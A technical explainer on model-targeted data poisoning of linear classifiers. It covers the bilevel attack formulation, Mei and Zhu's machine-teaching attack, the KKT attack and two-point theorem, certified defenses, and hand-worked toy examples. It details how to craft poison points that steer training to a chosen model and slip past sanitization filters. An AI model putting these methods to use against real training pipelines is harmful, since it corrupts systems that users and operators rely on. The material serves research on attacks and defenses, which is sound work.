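# Model-targeted data poisoning: steering training toward a chosen bad model

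## Training-set poisoning and the two-step attack

Model-targeted data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker first chooses a bad model, down to the values of its parameters, and then constructs training examples that make an ordinary training run produce that model. The attacker plants these examples in the training data but does not alter the training code or the finished model.

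The method is a form of data poisoning, which threatens any system that learns from data its owner did not produce. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that retrains on mail its users have labeled. Spammers can make the retrained filter less accurate by adding harmless words to their messages. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. Indiscriminate attacks try to raise the error over the whole test set, targeted attacks try to make the model misclassify a few particular inputs, and backdoor attacks plant a trigger pattern that changes the prediction for any input carrying it. The terms are a little confusing, because the target in "model-targeted" is a parameter vector rather than particular inputs.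 A model-targeted attack can therefore have an indiscriminate aim, and in much of the literature it does.

### Training as minimisation

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as pixel values or word counts. A linear model is a list of weights $\theta$ of the same length, and its prediction is the sign of the weighted sum $\theta^\top x$. Multiplying that sum by the true label $y$ gives the margin, $y\,\theta^\top x$, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

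A loss function turns the margin into a penalty. The hinge loss, which support vector machines (SVMs) use, is $\max(0, 1 - y\theta^\top x)$: it is zero once the margin reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\theta^\top x})$, has a similar shape without the corner, and never quite falls to zero. Training then means finding the weights with the smallest average loss plus a regulariser, a term that penalises large weights:

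$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily large weights count. The textbook name for the procedure is empirical risk minimisation.

For linear models both losses are convex in $\theta$. A function is convex when a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and the practical consequence is that it has no false valleys: wherever the slope is zero, the function is at its lowest. So the trained model satisfies a simple equation, the gradient condition:

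$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\hat\theta; x_i, y_i) + \lambda\hat\theta = 0$$

Training stops where the gradients from all the training points and the regulariser sum to zero. At the corner of the hinge loss, where the slope is undefined, it is enough that some value between the slopes on either side makes the sum zero. When training also constrains the weights, the condition gains extra terms and is called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) condition. With a convex loss, any weights that satisfy the condition are a minimum. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, so *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) requires only a zero gradient when it defines which models an attacker can produce.

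A small example can be worked through by hand. The dataset has 100 clean points, each with a single input equal to its label, either 1 or −1. The model is one number, $w$, which is also the margin on every point, so any positive $w$ classifies all 100 points correctly and any negative $w$ gets them all wrong. Training on these points gives exactly $w = 1$ with the hinge loss and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and about 1.63 with the logistic loss and $\lambda = 0.1$. Without a regulariser, the logistic loss would have no minimum here, because increasing $w$ always lowers it.

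The clean model is the one trained on the clean data alone, and on this toy dataset its weight $w$ is positive. If the attacker wants a target model with $w = -0.5$, that model misclassifies every clean point, with a logistic loss of about 0.97 per point. The slope of the logistic loss at −0.5 is about −0.62, so the 100 clean points contribute a total gradient of about −62, which pushes $w$ upwards during training. Ignoring the regulariser, the poison points must contribute a gradient of about +62 to keep $w$ at −0.5.

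### The attacker's problem on two levels

Without a target model, the natural way to state the attack is to maximise the harm directly. Write $D_c$ for the clean points, $D_p$ for the poison points and $\mathcal F$ for the admissible set, meaning the inputs and labels that the attacker may use. The problem is then

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal F} \; H(\hat\theta) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)$$

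with a fixed number of poison points. Here $L$ is the regularised training loss and $H$ is the harm, usually the loss on test data. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation, because one optimisation problem sits inside another: the attacker maximises over datasets, and to score each dataset someone has to solve the victim's training problem.

The poison points do not appear in $H$. They affect the harm only through the induced model $\hat\theta$, which is a complicated function of them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, note that such problems are in general non-convex and intractable to solve exactly, even when the inner training problem is convex. An attacker can instead move each poison point slightly in whichever direction raises the test loss. But finding that direction requires knowing how the trained weights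 shift when the point moves, which involves the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, and the search can still get stuck at a poor local optimum. For deep networks, the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes training until the inner problem converges, adjusting the poison, and then training again. The computation required has led many attackers to use shortcuts, as *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out.

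On the toy dataset, the trained model is a simple function of the poison if the only admissible inputs are 1 and −1, the loss is logistic and there is no regularisation. The attacker's only useful move is to add mislabelled copies, points whose input times label equals −1. After $m$ of them, training gives $w = \ln(100/m)$. With three copies $w$ is 3.5, and with 99 it is 0.01, which still produces no errors on the clean data. At 101 copies $w$ is −0.01 and every clean point is misclassified. An attacker guided by the error rate would therefore see no change for the first 99 points. Koh and colleagues instead maximise a smooth loss, which shows the attacker which direction to move in but doesn't reduce the computation needed for retraining. Real datasets also have no formula like $\ln(100/m)$ for the trained model.

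### Choosing the model first

Suya and colleagues call attacks that try to solve the two-level problem directly "objective-driven", because they optimize for the harm itself. A model-targeted attack instead has two steps. The attacker first searches for a parameter vector $\theta_p$ that does the desired damage, without considering poison points, and then looks for points that make training produce $\theta_p$. Mei and Zhu used a target model in a poisoning attack in 2015. Koh and colleagues, who call the target "decoy parameters", later based a fast attack on the two steps.

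What makes the second step easier is that $\theta_p$ no longer moves. The attacker can put it straight into the gradient condition, where the contribution of the clean data becomes a constant. Leaving out the regulariser, what remains is

$$\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_p; \tilde x, \tilde y) \;=\; -\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_p; x, y)$$

Computing the right-hand side takes one pass over the clean data. An equation has replaced the inner minimisation, so the attacker can test a candidate poison set without training anything. In the toy case, the right-hand side is about 62.2 and each mislabelled copy contributes 0.378 when $w = -0.5$, so the attacker needs 165 copies. Retraining with those copies confirms this, since it gives $w = \ln(100/165) \approx -0.50$.

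A second advantage, which Suya and colleagues stress, is that the attacker's goal affects only the choice of $\theta_p$. The same second step works whether the attacker wants to ruin a classifier for everybody or make it fail for one group of people. An objective-driven method often needs redesigning when the objective changes.

In principle, splitting the attack into two steps doesn't make it weaker. The optimal poison points for the two-level problem produce some model, and an attacker who chose that model as the target could use the same points. In practice, nobody knows that model in advance. Any loss in effectiveness therefore comes from choosing a poor target in the first step, because the search for a target doesn't account for what the second step can achieve.

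An attacker can choose a target that takes more poison than necessary. Reaching a target of −0.5 takes 165 mislabelled copies, while a target of −0.01 misclassifies exactly the same points and takes 101. The extra 64 copies only make the model more confident in its errors. An attacker can also choose a target that the available points cannot produce. Lu and colleagues prove that for some targets, no poison set below a certain size will work, however the attacker designs it. Koh and colleagues give the intuition that if the target fits the clean data badly, some other model will probably fit the combined data better, and training will find that one.

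In their experiments, however, Koh and colleagues found that aiming at a very damaging model and falling short sometimes did more harm than exactly reaching a modestly damaging one. Getting closer to the target therefore does not guarantee more damage, so the two need separate measurements.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Following earlier work, Suya and colleagues describe the attack as a game with four steps. First, the clean training set is drawn. The attacker, who sees that set and knows the training procedure, then picks a target model. Next, the attacker generates the poison points. Finally, the victim trains on the clean and poison points together. The attacker can add points but can't change or remove existing ones, because that usually requires administrative access. The added points can have any labels and any features within the input space.

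Other versions change what the attacker knows and can do. Koh and colleagues also let the attacker see the test set and the strength of the regulariser, which a real victim would tune on the poisoned data. In their setup, though, a filter discards anomalous-looking points before training, so the attacker can only use points that pass the filter and fit the data's format (pixel values between 0 and 1, say, or whole-number word counts). *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) considers attacks on transport systems in which the attacker changes existing data as little as possible to reach a predefined solution.

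The attacker's ability to add training points is the easiest of the attack's assumptions to believe, since opening a user account may be enough. Cinà and colleagues list real cases. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive statements, and extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens with an antisemitic label to corrupt Google's image search. However, these attackers didn't need to compute gradients or see the training set.

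The assumption that the attacker has full knowledge is much harder to believe, and Suya and colleagues concede that it "may be unrealistic for many scenarios". The usual defence is that it covers the worst case, since a system that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less. That is a good reason for a defender to assume full knowledge, but it doesn't show that an outsider could repeat a successful laboratory attack.

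Model-targeted attacks seem especially sensitive to gaps in the attacker's knowledge of the clean data, because the second step uses those data directly. If the toy dataset held 200 clean points but the attacker had counted 100, the same 165 copies would leave $w$ at about 0.19, and the model would make no errors. An attacker without access to the training data can train a stand-in model on similar data and hope that the poison also works on the real model. Cinà and colleagues report that this has worked against logistic classifiers.

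### Counting the poison

The amount of poison matters as much as its design. The poison ratio is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean points. The poison's share of the final training set is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, so a ratio of 0.03 is a share of 2.9%, and a ratio of 1 is a share of 50%. The ratio has no upper limit. The 165 copies above are a ratio of 1.65, or 62% of the final set.

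Papers do not always specify whether a poisoning percentage is relative to the clean points or to the whole training set. Koh and colleagues refer to a fraction of poisoned points but divide by the number of clean points. The difference is small at their limit of 3% but matters at higher doses. For example, "60% poison" could mean a poison-to-clean ratio of 0.6, which makes poison 37.5% of the final set, or a 60% share of the final set, which requires a ratio of 1.5. Koh and colleagues chose their limit because real attackers might control only a small part of the data. Cinà and colleagues similarly question whether attacks that perturb a large part of the training set are realistic, because many applications collect their data from large numbers of people.

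A ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing the admissible set. In the toy example, a ratio of 0.03 lets the attacker add three points. When inputs are limited to 1 and −1, three mislabelled copies cause no errors. But if an input of 100 is allowed, three points with that input and the label −1 are enough to pull $w$ down to about −0.016, which misclassifies all 100 clean points.

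## Local search and the first target models, 2012 to 2017

The first attack on support vector machines, described in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), had no target model. It moved a single mislabelled training point, a little at a time, in whichever direction made the retrained classifier worse.

### Moving one point uphill

The attacker copies a clean point, flips the copy's label and adds it to the training set, then changes only its features. The attacker measures the harm as the retrained SVM's total hinge loss on a separately drawn validation set. To increase this loss by gradient ascent, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to the poison point's features.

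Training an SVM sorts the points into three groups: those exactly on the margin, those that violate it, and "reserve points" that lie beyond it and have no influence on the weights. As long as no point changes group, a small move of the poison point shifts the weights smoothly, and the optimality conditions reduce to a system of linear equations for the rate of that shift. The attacker combines this rate with the effect of the weights on the validation loss to compute the gradient, takes a short step along it, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss barely changes.

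The method is slow because the steps have to be short. A long step could push some point into another group, and the longest safe step is hard to know in advance. Testing several lengths would require several updates, each taking a lot of computation, so Biggio and colleagues used a small constant step. To make more than one poison point, they optimised the points one after another.

The search can end at a poor local optimum. It can also stop early if the poison point becomes a reserve point, because its influence then drops to zero.

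A point that still violates the margin can get stuck too. In the toy dataset, with the hinge loss and $\lambda = 0.1$, training still gives exactly $w = 1$ after one poison point with input 1 and label −1 is added. Increasing the poison input to 10 or 50 changes nothing, because the clean points all sit at the corner of the hinge loss, where they can balance any total slope up to 100. $w$ begins to fall only when the input reaches about 90, and just past 100 it turns negative and the model gets every clean point wrong. A single point would therefore be enough if inputs that large were admissible, but the gradient at the starting position is zero, so a local search would never leave it. Koh and colleagues ran into a related problem with the hinge loss on real data, and used a smoothed version of the loss to compute their gradients.

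Even so, the attack worked well in its original setting. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to tell two handwritten digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0), using 100 training images from MNIST. In the runs they show in detail, adding one poison point (a poison ratio of 0.01) raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. But each point has a lot of influence in such a small training set, the results varied widely between runs, and the victim did not filter its data.

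The attack does much less damage against a filter. Koh and colleagues tested a version of it on the Enron spam dataset, moving each poison point back into the set the filter allows after every step. At a poisoning ratio of 0.03, it raised the test error from 3% to at most 10%. Their improved version took 286 minutes to reach 17%, while their KKT attack, which solves for poison points that produce a chosen target model, took 27 seconds. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) notes that the gradient is accurate only if the victim's model is retrained almost to convergence at each step, which is a further limit because deep networks usually stop training well before that.

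### A target model in the attacker's cost

The idea of fixing the final model in advance came from machine teaching, which *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines as the search for the best training set, given a learning algorithm and a target model. The original application was education, where a teacher designs a lesson so that a student learns the right concept. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) replaced the teacher with an attacker and the student with a learning system.

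Their attacker changes the features of existing training points and leaves the labels alone. For an SVM or logistic regression, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{X}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat w(X) - w^*\|^2 \;+\; \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|X - X_0\|^2$$

where $X_0$ holds the original features, $X$ the altered ones, $w^*$ is the target model and $\hat w(X)$ is the induced model. The first term, which Mei and Zhu call the attacker's risk, is the squared distance from the target. The second, the effort, is the total squared change to the data, and $\gamma$ sets its price. No points are added, so there is no poison ratio, and effort takes its place as the measure of how much the attacker had to do.

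This is still a two-level problem, because $\hat w(X)$ is the result of training. Mei and Zhu replace the training problem with its KKT conditions. Without constraints on the weights, this is the gradient condition $f(X, \hat w) = 0$, where $f$ is the total gradient of the training loss. The condition must continue to hold when the data change slightly, so differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial X} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial X}$$

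The matrix to invert contains the second derivatives of the training loss. With this formula, the attacker can compute how the whole cost changes with each feature of each training point. In each round of the attack, the attacker takes a gradient step on the data, moves the data back into the permitted range if the step has left it, and retrains the model to find the new $\hat w$.

Mei and Zhu use the KKT conditions to compute a gradient, but their attack still requires retraining the model. Later two-step attacks avoid retraining by substituting the target model $w^*$ into the KKT conditions. Mei and Zhu instead let the induced model vary and penalise its distance from the target. One advantage is that the attacker can stop short of the target when getting closer isn't worth the extra edits.

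In one experiment, the victim was a logistic regression spam filter trained on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, mostly word and character frequencies. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. To create the target model, Mei and Zhu set the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email and trained on the result. That altered dataset produces the target exactly, so it is already a successful attack. It served as the baseline, with an effort of 390. The gradient method also reduced the distance from the target to zero, with an effort of 232, about 40% less. It mainly lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer distinguished the two. A similar experiment on an SVM that predicts wine quality needed an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method.

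These results show that an attacker can reach a chosen model with less tampering than the obvious attack requires. How much damage a given amount of tampering can do remains unclear, because the targets were close variants of useful models and Mei and Zhu measured success by distance from the target rather than by test error.

The definition of effort also affects what the attack looks like. Mei and Zhu show this with a linear regression on the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The clean data have a slope of about −0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by making the slope zero. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack alters nearly every year slightly, by at most 5 days if the slope is exactly −0.1. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year, but for the same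 slope it must add about 170 frozen days, which anyone who checked the data would notice.

These solutions are exact formulas for regression, but the gradient search used for classifiers is not guaranteed to find the best attack. Mei and Zhu state that their SVM attack is a convex problem and refer to a longer version of the paper for the proof, a technical report with the same title (Mei and Zhu, 2014). They later told Steinhardt, Koh and Liang that the claim was incorrect. The method can therefore get stuck in a local optimum, like the attack of Biggio and colleagues. It also requires features that can change continuously, and Mei and Zhu left attacks on discrete data, such as flipped labels, for future work.

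### An attack and a damage bound from the same procedure

A defender learns very little from a failed local search, since a better search might have succeeded. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for an upper limit on the damage from any attack of a given size. They dropped the target model and returned to indiscriminate poisoning, against a victim that filters out anomalous points and trains on the rest.

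Their main step is to replace the attacker's objective with one that is easier to handle. If the test data resemble the clean training data and the model doesn't overfit, the test loss is close to the loss on the clean points. That loss can't exceed the combined loss on clean and poison points, since losses are never negative. So the attacker can maximise the combined loss, which is the same quantity that training minimises. With $\epsilon$ as the poison ratio and $n$ as the number of clean points, this gives

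$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal F}\,\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\!\!\sum_{D_c \cup D_p}\!\! \ell(\theta; x, y) \;\le\; \min_\theta \Big[\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{D_c} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F} \ell(\theta; x, y) \Big]$$

On the left-hand side, the attacker chooses the poison before the model is trained. On the right-hand side, the model is fixed first, which can only help the attacker, because the poison can now depend on the model. The best poison set then consists of copies of the admissible point with the highest loss under that model. The expression in square brackets, denoted $U(\theta)$, is an upper bound on the left-hand side for any $\theta$. If the loss is convex, $U$ is convex too, so gradient descent can find its minimum.

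The algorithm runs one round per poison point. In each round it finds the admissible point with the highest loss under the current model, adds that point to the attack, and moves the model one gradient step towards a lower $U$. For a linear classifier, this is the point with the most negative margin within the filter's limits, which standard solvers can find quickly when the features are continuous. The certificate is the lowest value of $U$ found in any round.

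A result from online learning, the study of algorithms that update a model as data arrive, shows that the certificate nearly matches the combined loss that the attack achieves. An online algorithm's regret is the total loss of its successive models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Here the loss in each round is the current value of $U$, so its average is at least as high as the certificate. The best single model in hindsight is the one produced by training on the clean and collected points together, so its average loss is the combined loss that the attack achieves. The gap is therefore at most the average regret, which shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

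However, the guarantee covers the combined loss, which can be high even when the model makes no errors on clean data. On the toy dataset, with the hinge loss, no regulariser and inputs limited to 1 and −1, the bound at a ratio of 0.03 is 0.06. Three mislabelled copies reach this bound exactly, but training still gives $w = 1$, and all of the loss comes from the three poison points.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that knows the true centre of each class and discards points too far from it. No real defender has this information, so the test represents a best case for the defence. They used two image datasets, MNIST 1–7 (13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7) and Dogfish (1,800 images of dogs and fish). At poisoning ratios up to 0.3, no attack they tried raised the error of an SVM above 4% on either dataset. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST 1–7 and 10% for Dogfish.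 In the same experiments, the older method of gradient ascent on the test loss did less damage than the new attack, apparently because it got stuck in local optima.

Text was much easier to attack. On the IMDB dataset of 25,000 film reviews, a ratio of 0.03 raised the error from 12% to 23%, despite the same kind of filter. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the classification, which gives the attacker many options within the filter's limits. The certificate was also less informative here, because the upper bound was far above what the attack achieved.

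A real filter has to estimate the class centres from data that already contain the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested such a filter on MNIST 1–7 at a ratio of 0.3, their attack raised the error from 1% to 40%, far above the 7% limit for the idealised filter. On Dogfish the error rose from 1% to 22%. The attack on MNIST 1–7 put almost all the poison in one place, which moved the estimated centre of a class and tilted the filter's boundary until it accepted points well outside the original limits. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both datasets were safe at ratios up to 0.05.

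The certificates assume that the training loss is convex, that the test data resemble the clean training data, and that the filter does not remove clean points that matter. The second assumption also limits the min-max attack to raising overall error, with no setting that directs the harm at a particular group. Biggio and colleagues, by contrast, could have filled their validation set with examples from one group, and Mei and Zhu could aim at any weight vector.

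The attack also performs poorly at low poisoning ratios when the filter discards the points a model fits worst. Koh and colleagues ran a slightly strengthened version against such a filter on Enron at a ratio of 0.03, and the error reached only 10.0%. The attack picks points with the highest possible loss, but when there are few of them, the model fits the clean data instead, and the filter can detect the poison points by their high losses. Koh and colleagues corrected this by reintroducing a target model and using only poison points that it fits well, which raised the error to 23.7%. Suya and colleagues later built an attack that also adds one point at a time but steers the model towards a fixed target.

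## Solving for poison points from optimality conditions, 2018

The min-max attack adds whichever admissible points have the highest loss, so the attacker doesn't choose the resulting model. Koh and colleagues also developed the KKT attack, named after the optimality conditions it relies on, which starts with a chosen model and finds data that would produce it. Unlike Mei and Zhu's attack, it needs no retraining during the search. The preprint appeared in 2018 and the journal version in 2022.

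### From a target to a set of points

The attack starts from a target model $\theta_p$, which Koh and colleagues obtain by training on data that include mislabelled examples. The attacker then computes the average gradient of the clean data at that target:

$$g_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_p; x, y)$$

The result is a fixed list of numbers, one per weight, which the poison points have to cancel together with the pull of the regulariser. If the victim averages the loss over all $n(1+\epsilon)$ training points, where $\epsilon$ is the poison ratio, the condition is

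$$g_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p} \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_p; \tilde x, \tilde y) + (1+\epsilon)\,\lambda\theta_p = 0$$

The factor $1+\epsilon$ appears because the regulariser is added to the average loss, so its weight relative to the clean data increases as the training set grows.

With a limited number of points, the attacker often can't satisfy this equation exactly, so the KKT attack minimises the squared length of the left-hand side over all allowed poison points. If the minimum is zero and the training loss is convex, the target is a solution of the victim's training problem. If the minimum is above zero, the gradient at the target is not zero, and training will end somewhere else.

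In this form, the search is very large. On the IMDB film reviews, a poison ratio of 0.03 allows 750 poison points with 89,527 features each, or about 67 million unknowns. Koh and colleagues prove that the attacker needs only two distinct points, one per class, each repeated as often as necessary. Let $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ be the number of positive and negative copies, each divided by $n$. With the hinge loss, the problem becomes

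$$\min_{\tilde x_+,\,\tilde x_-}\; \big\|\, g_c - \epsilon_+\tilde x_+ + \epsilon_-\tilde x_- + (1+\epsilon)\lambda\theta_p \,\big\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta_p^\top \tilde x_+ \le 1,\qquad -\theta_p^\top \tilde x_- \le 1,\qquad (\tilde x_+, 1),\,(\tilde x_-, -1)\in\mathcal F$$

The two inequalities keep each poison point's margin on the target model at or below 1. Above 1, the hinge loss is flat, so the point would contribute no gradient.

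The attacker still has to decide how to divide the copies between the classes, and does this with a grid search. The search finds the best pair of points for each split and keeps the split with the smallest leftover gradient.

The split of poison points between the positive and negative classes matters most when the classifier has an intercept, a constant added to the weighted sum. Every positive poison point with a nonzero loss contributes −1 to the intercept's gradient and every negative one contributes +1, whatever their features, so only the split can cancel the clean data's contribution to that gradient.

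With two classes, the grid search takes little compute. Dividing the poison between them in steps of 5% gives 21 splits, each with its own small optimisation problem. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) also attributes the attack's speed to the efficiency of grid search for binary classification. With ten classes, the same steps would give about 10 million splits.

### Why the hinge loss makes the search easy

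For a fixed split, the expression inside the norm is linear in the features of the two poison points, because the hinge gradient of a point with positive loss is $-\tilde y\tilde x$. The squared length of a linear expression is convex, and the two margin limits are linear. If the admissible set is also convex, a standard solver can find the best pair of points without getting stuck in a local optimum. Pixel values between 0 and 1 form a convex set, but whole-number word counts don't, because the average of two counts may be a fraction. For text, Koh and colleagues therefore allow fractional counts first and then round them.

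The logistic loss has no such property. Its gradient is

$$-\tilde y\,\tilde x\;\frac{1}{1+e^{\tilde y\,\theta_p^\top \tilde x}}$$

where the features appear twice, once as a multiplier and once inside the exponential. Making the features larger increases the multiplier, but if the target model already fits the poison point, it also makes the fraction smaller.

The toy dataset shows the effect. At the target $w = -0.5$, a mislabelled point with an input of size 1 contributes a gradient of 0.378. The contribution grows to about 0.56 at an input of 2.6, then shrinks back to 0.378 at about 5. As calculated earlier, 165 copies with an input of 1 produce this target without a regulariser. If the admissible set allowed it, 165 copies with an input of about 5 would too, but 165 copies with an input between those values would push the weight too far. The problem is therefore not convex, because in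 a convex problem every point between two solutions is also a solution. An attacker facing a logistic victim can still search for poison points with gradient descent, but may find only a local optimum. Gradient canceling, a later method for neural networks, has the same limitation.

### Two distinct points are enough

By the two-point theorem, if some collection of poison points produces a given binary SVM or logistic regression model, then copies of at most two distinct points, one in each class, can produce the same model without using more points in total. The theorem assumes that the admissible inputs for each class form a convex set that doesn't depend on the poison the attacker adds, and it allows fractional numbers of copies. It extends to other binary losses that depend only on the margin, provided their slope changes with the margin in a suitable way.

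To see why, take all the poison points labelled +1. Point $i$ contributes a gradient of $-p_i x_i$, where $p_i$ is the steepness of the loss at that point's margin. The attacker can replace these points with copies of their weighted average,

$$x^* = \frac{\sum_i p_i x_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

This average is admissible because the set of admissible inputs is convex. Its gradient points in the same direction as the total gradient of the original points, so some number of copies of the average reproduces that total.

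The number of copies is no larger than the number of points they replace. With the hinge loss, $p_i = 1$ for every point with a positive loss, so $x^*$ is the ordinary average of those points and also has a positive loss. The two numbers are then equal. For example, if the inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both have a margin below 1, they contribute a total gradient of $-(2,2)$, and so do two copies of $(1,1)$. With the logistic loss, the steepness varies from point to point, but at $x^*$ it is never less than the average over the original points, so the attacker needs the same number of copies or fewer. Repeating the argument for the negative class leaves two distinct points.

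Koh and colleagues prove the theorem using Carathéodory numbers. The Carathéodory number of a set is the smallest $k$ such that any weighted average of points in the set is also a weighted average of only $k$ of them. For a set in $d$ dimensions it is at most $d+1$. On IMDB, this general bound is too loose to help, because it would allow up to 89,528 distinct points and the attacker can add only 750. But the set used in the proof contains every gradient that a single poison point in one class can contribute, along with all scaled-down versions of those gradients. The averaging argument shows that this set is convex, so its Carathéodory number is 1, because any weighted average of its points is already in the set.

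The theorem limits the number of distinct points, not the total amount of poison. It reduces the unknowns on IMDB from 67 million to about 179,000, but the attacker may still need all 750 copies. It also assumes that some poison set already produces the model, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular target is reachable at a given ratio.

### A worked example

A reader can check the whole calculation by hand on the toy dataset. Suppose the victim uses the hinge loss with a regulariser of $0.05w^2$ (so $\lambda = 0.1$), inputs must lie between −1 and 1, and the attacker wants $w = -0.5$.

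At that target, each of the 100 clean points has a margin of −0.5 and contributes a gradient of −1. The most useful admissible poison is a point whose input times label is −1. It has a margin of 0.5 under the target, so it still has a loss, and it contributes a gradient of +1. With $m$ copies, the condition is

$$-100 + m + 0.1\times(-0.5)\times(100+m) = 0$$

which gives $m = 105/0.95$, or about 110.5 copies. Without the regulariser, the answer is 100. The regulariser raises the price because it pulls the weight back towards zero, the same direction in which the clean data push it.

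Without regularisation, the 100 copies satisfy the gradient condition but don't determine where training ends. The total hinge loss is the same for every $w$ between −1 and 1, so the victim could end up at the target or at $w = 1$, which makes no errors on the clean data. With 101 copies, the minimum moves to −1. A regulariser removes this ambiguity by making the loss strictly convex, which leaves only one solution.

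With 110 copies, $w \approx -0.48$, and with 111, $w \approx -0.52$. The attacker can't add half a point, but can reach the target exactly by using 111 copies with an input of about 0.996 instead of 1. With 150 copies, the right input size is 0.75, which the KKT attack would find by minimising the leftover gradient. Smaller inputs require more copies, and with inputs of size 0.5 the same target takes more than 233.

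The model has no intercept, so an input of 1 labelled −1 has the same effect as an input of −1 labelled +1. This example therefore needs only one distinct poison point, and the split between the classes makes no difference. The poison ratio is still about 1.1, so more than half of the final training set is poison.

### The influence attack as a comparison

Koh and colleagues compared the KKT attack with an improved form of the gradient ascent that Biggio and colleagues had introduced. They call it the influence attack because it uses influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a trained model changes when one training point changes. The attacker moves each poison point along the gradient of the test loss $H$:

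$$\nabla_{\tilde x} H(\hat\theta) \;\propto\; -\,\nabla_\theta H(\hat\theta)^\top A^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

where $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The last factor measures how the poison point's gradient changes with its features, the inverse matrix converts that into a change in the trained weights, and the first factor converts the change in weights into harm.

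The two-point theorem also applies here, so the attacker can optimise two distinct points, with many copies of each, instead of computing a separate gradient for every poison point. Each step still requires retraining and a calculation with $A^{-1}$.

On the Enron spam dataset, with a poison ratio of 0.03, the influence attack raised the test error from 3% to 18.3%, and the KKT attack raised it to 22.5%. The KKT attack reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds, while the influence attack took 286 minutes, more than 600 times as long. The exact factor depends on the dataset and the software, but the influence attack is slower mainly because it repeatedly retrains the model.

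The KKT attack did more damage even though only the influence attack maximises test loss directly. This is probably because the influence attack is a local search on a non-convex problem, while the KKT attack reliably solves a simpler, convex problem for each split. This advantage only helps if the attacker has already found a damaging target, and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* also notes that the attack's success depends on the choice of target.

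On IMDB, the KKT attack raised the test error from 12% to 27.8% at the same ratio. The highest test errors from Koh and colleagues' three attacks were 24% on Enron and 29% on IMDB, so the KKT attack came close to the best on both datasets. The victims in these experiments filtered their training data using methods that included checks on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular-value decomposition (which finds the main directions of variation in the data). These defences defeated older attacks that ignored them, but did not prevent the damage from the three new ones.

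The evidence for the KKT attack in these experiments comes from the text datasets Enron and IMDB. Koh and colleagues also report results on the image datasets MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, but only for the influence attack. Steinhardt and colleagues had found filtered image data much harder to poison than text, so the KKT results may not be typical of linear classifiers.

### A fixed number of points and no guarantee of arrival

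The attacker has to choose the number of poison points before solving for them, because the split between the classes and the weight of the regulariser both depend on that number. Choosing more points than necessary wastes poison. If the number is too low, the attack still returns points, but they may not move the model close to the target.

In the toy example with the regulariser, the attack can greatly reduce the total gradient at the target, its own measure of progress, without changing the retrained model. The gradient is −105 without poison and about −28 with 81 copies of the best admissible point, a 73% drop in magnitude. Retraining with those copies still gives $w = 1$, the same as the clean model, because the clean points at the corner of the hinge loss balance the poison. The weight starts to fall at 82 copies and becomes negative only at 101.

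A small leftover gradient doesn't guarantee that the induced model is close to the target either. If the training loss is smooth near the target and the leftover gradient is $r$, the induced model differs from the target by approximately $-A^{-1}r$, with $A$ now evaluated at the target. A leftover gradient of a given size therefore moves the model further in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. The KKT attack minimises the ordinary length of $r$, which weights all directions equally regardless of how much each one affects the errors.

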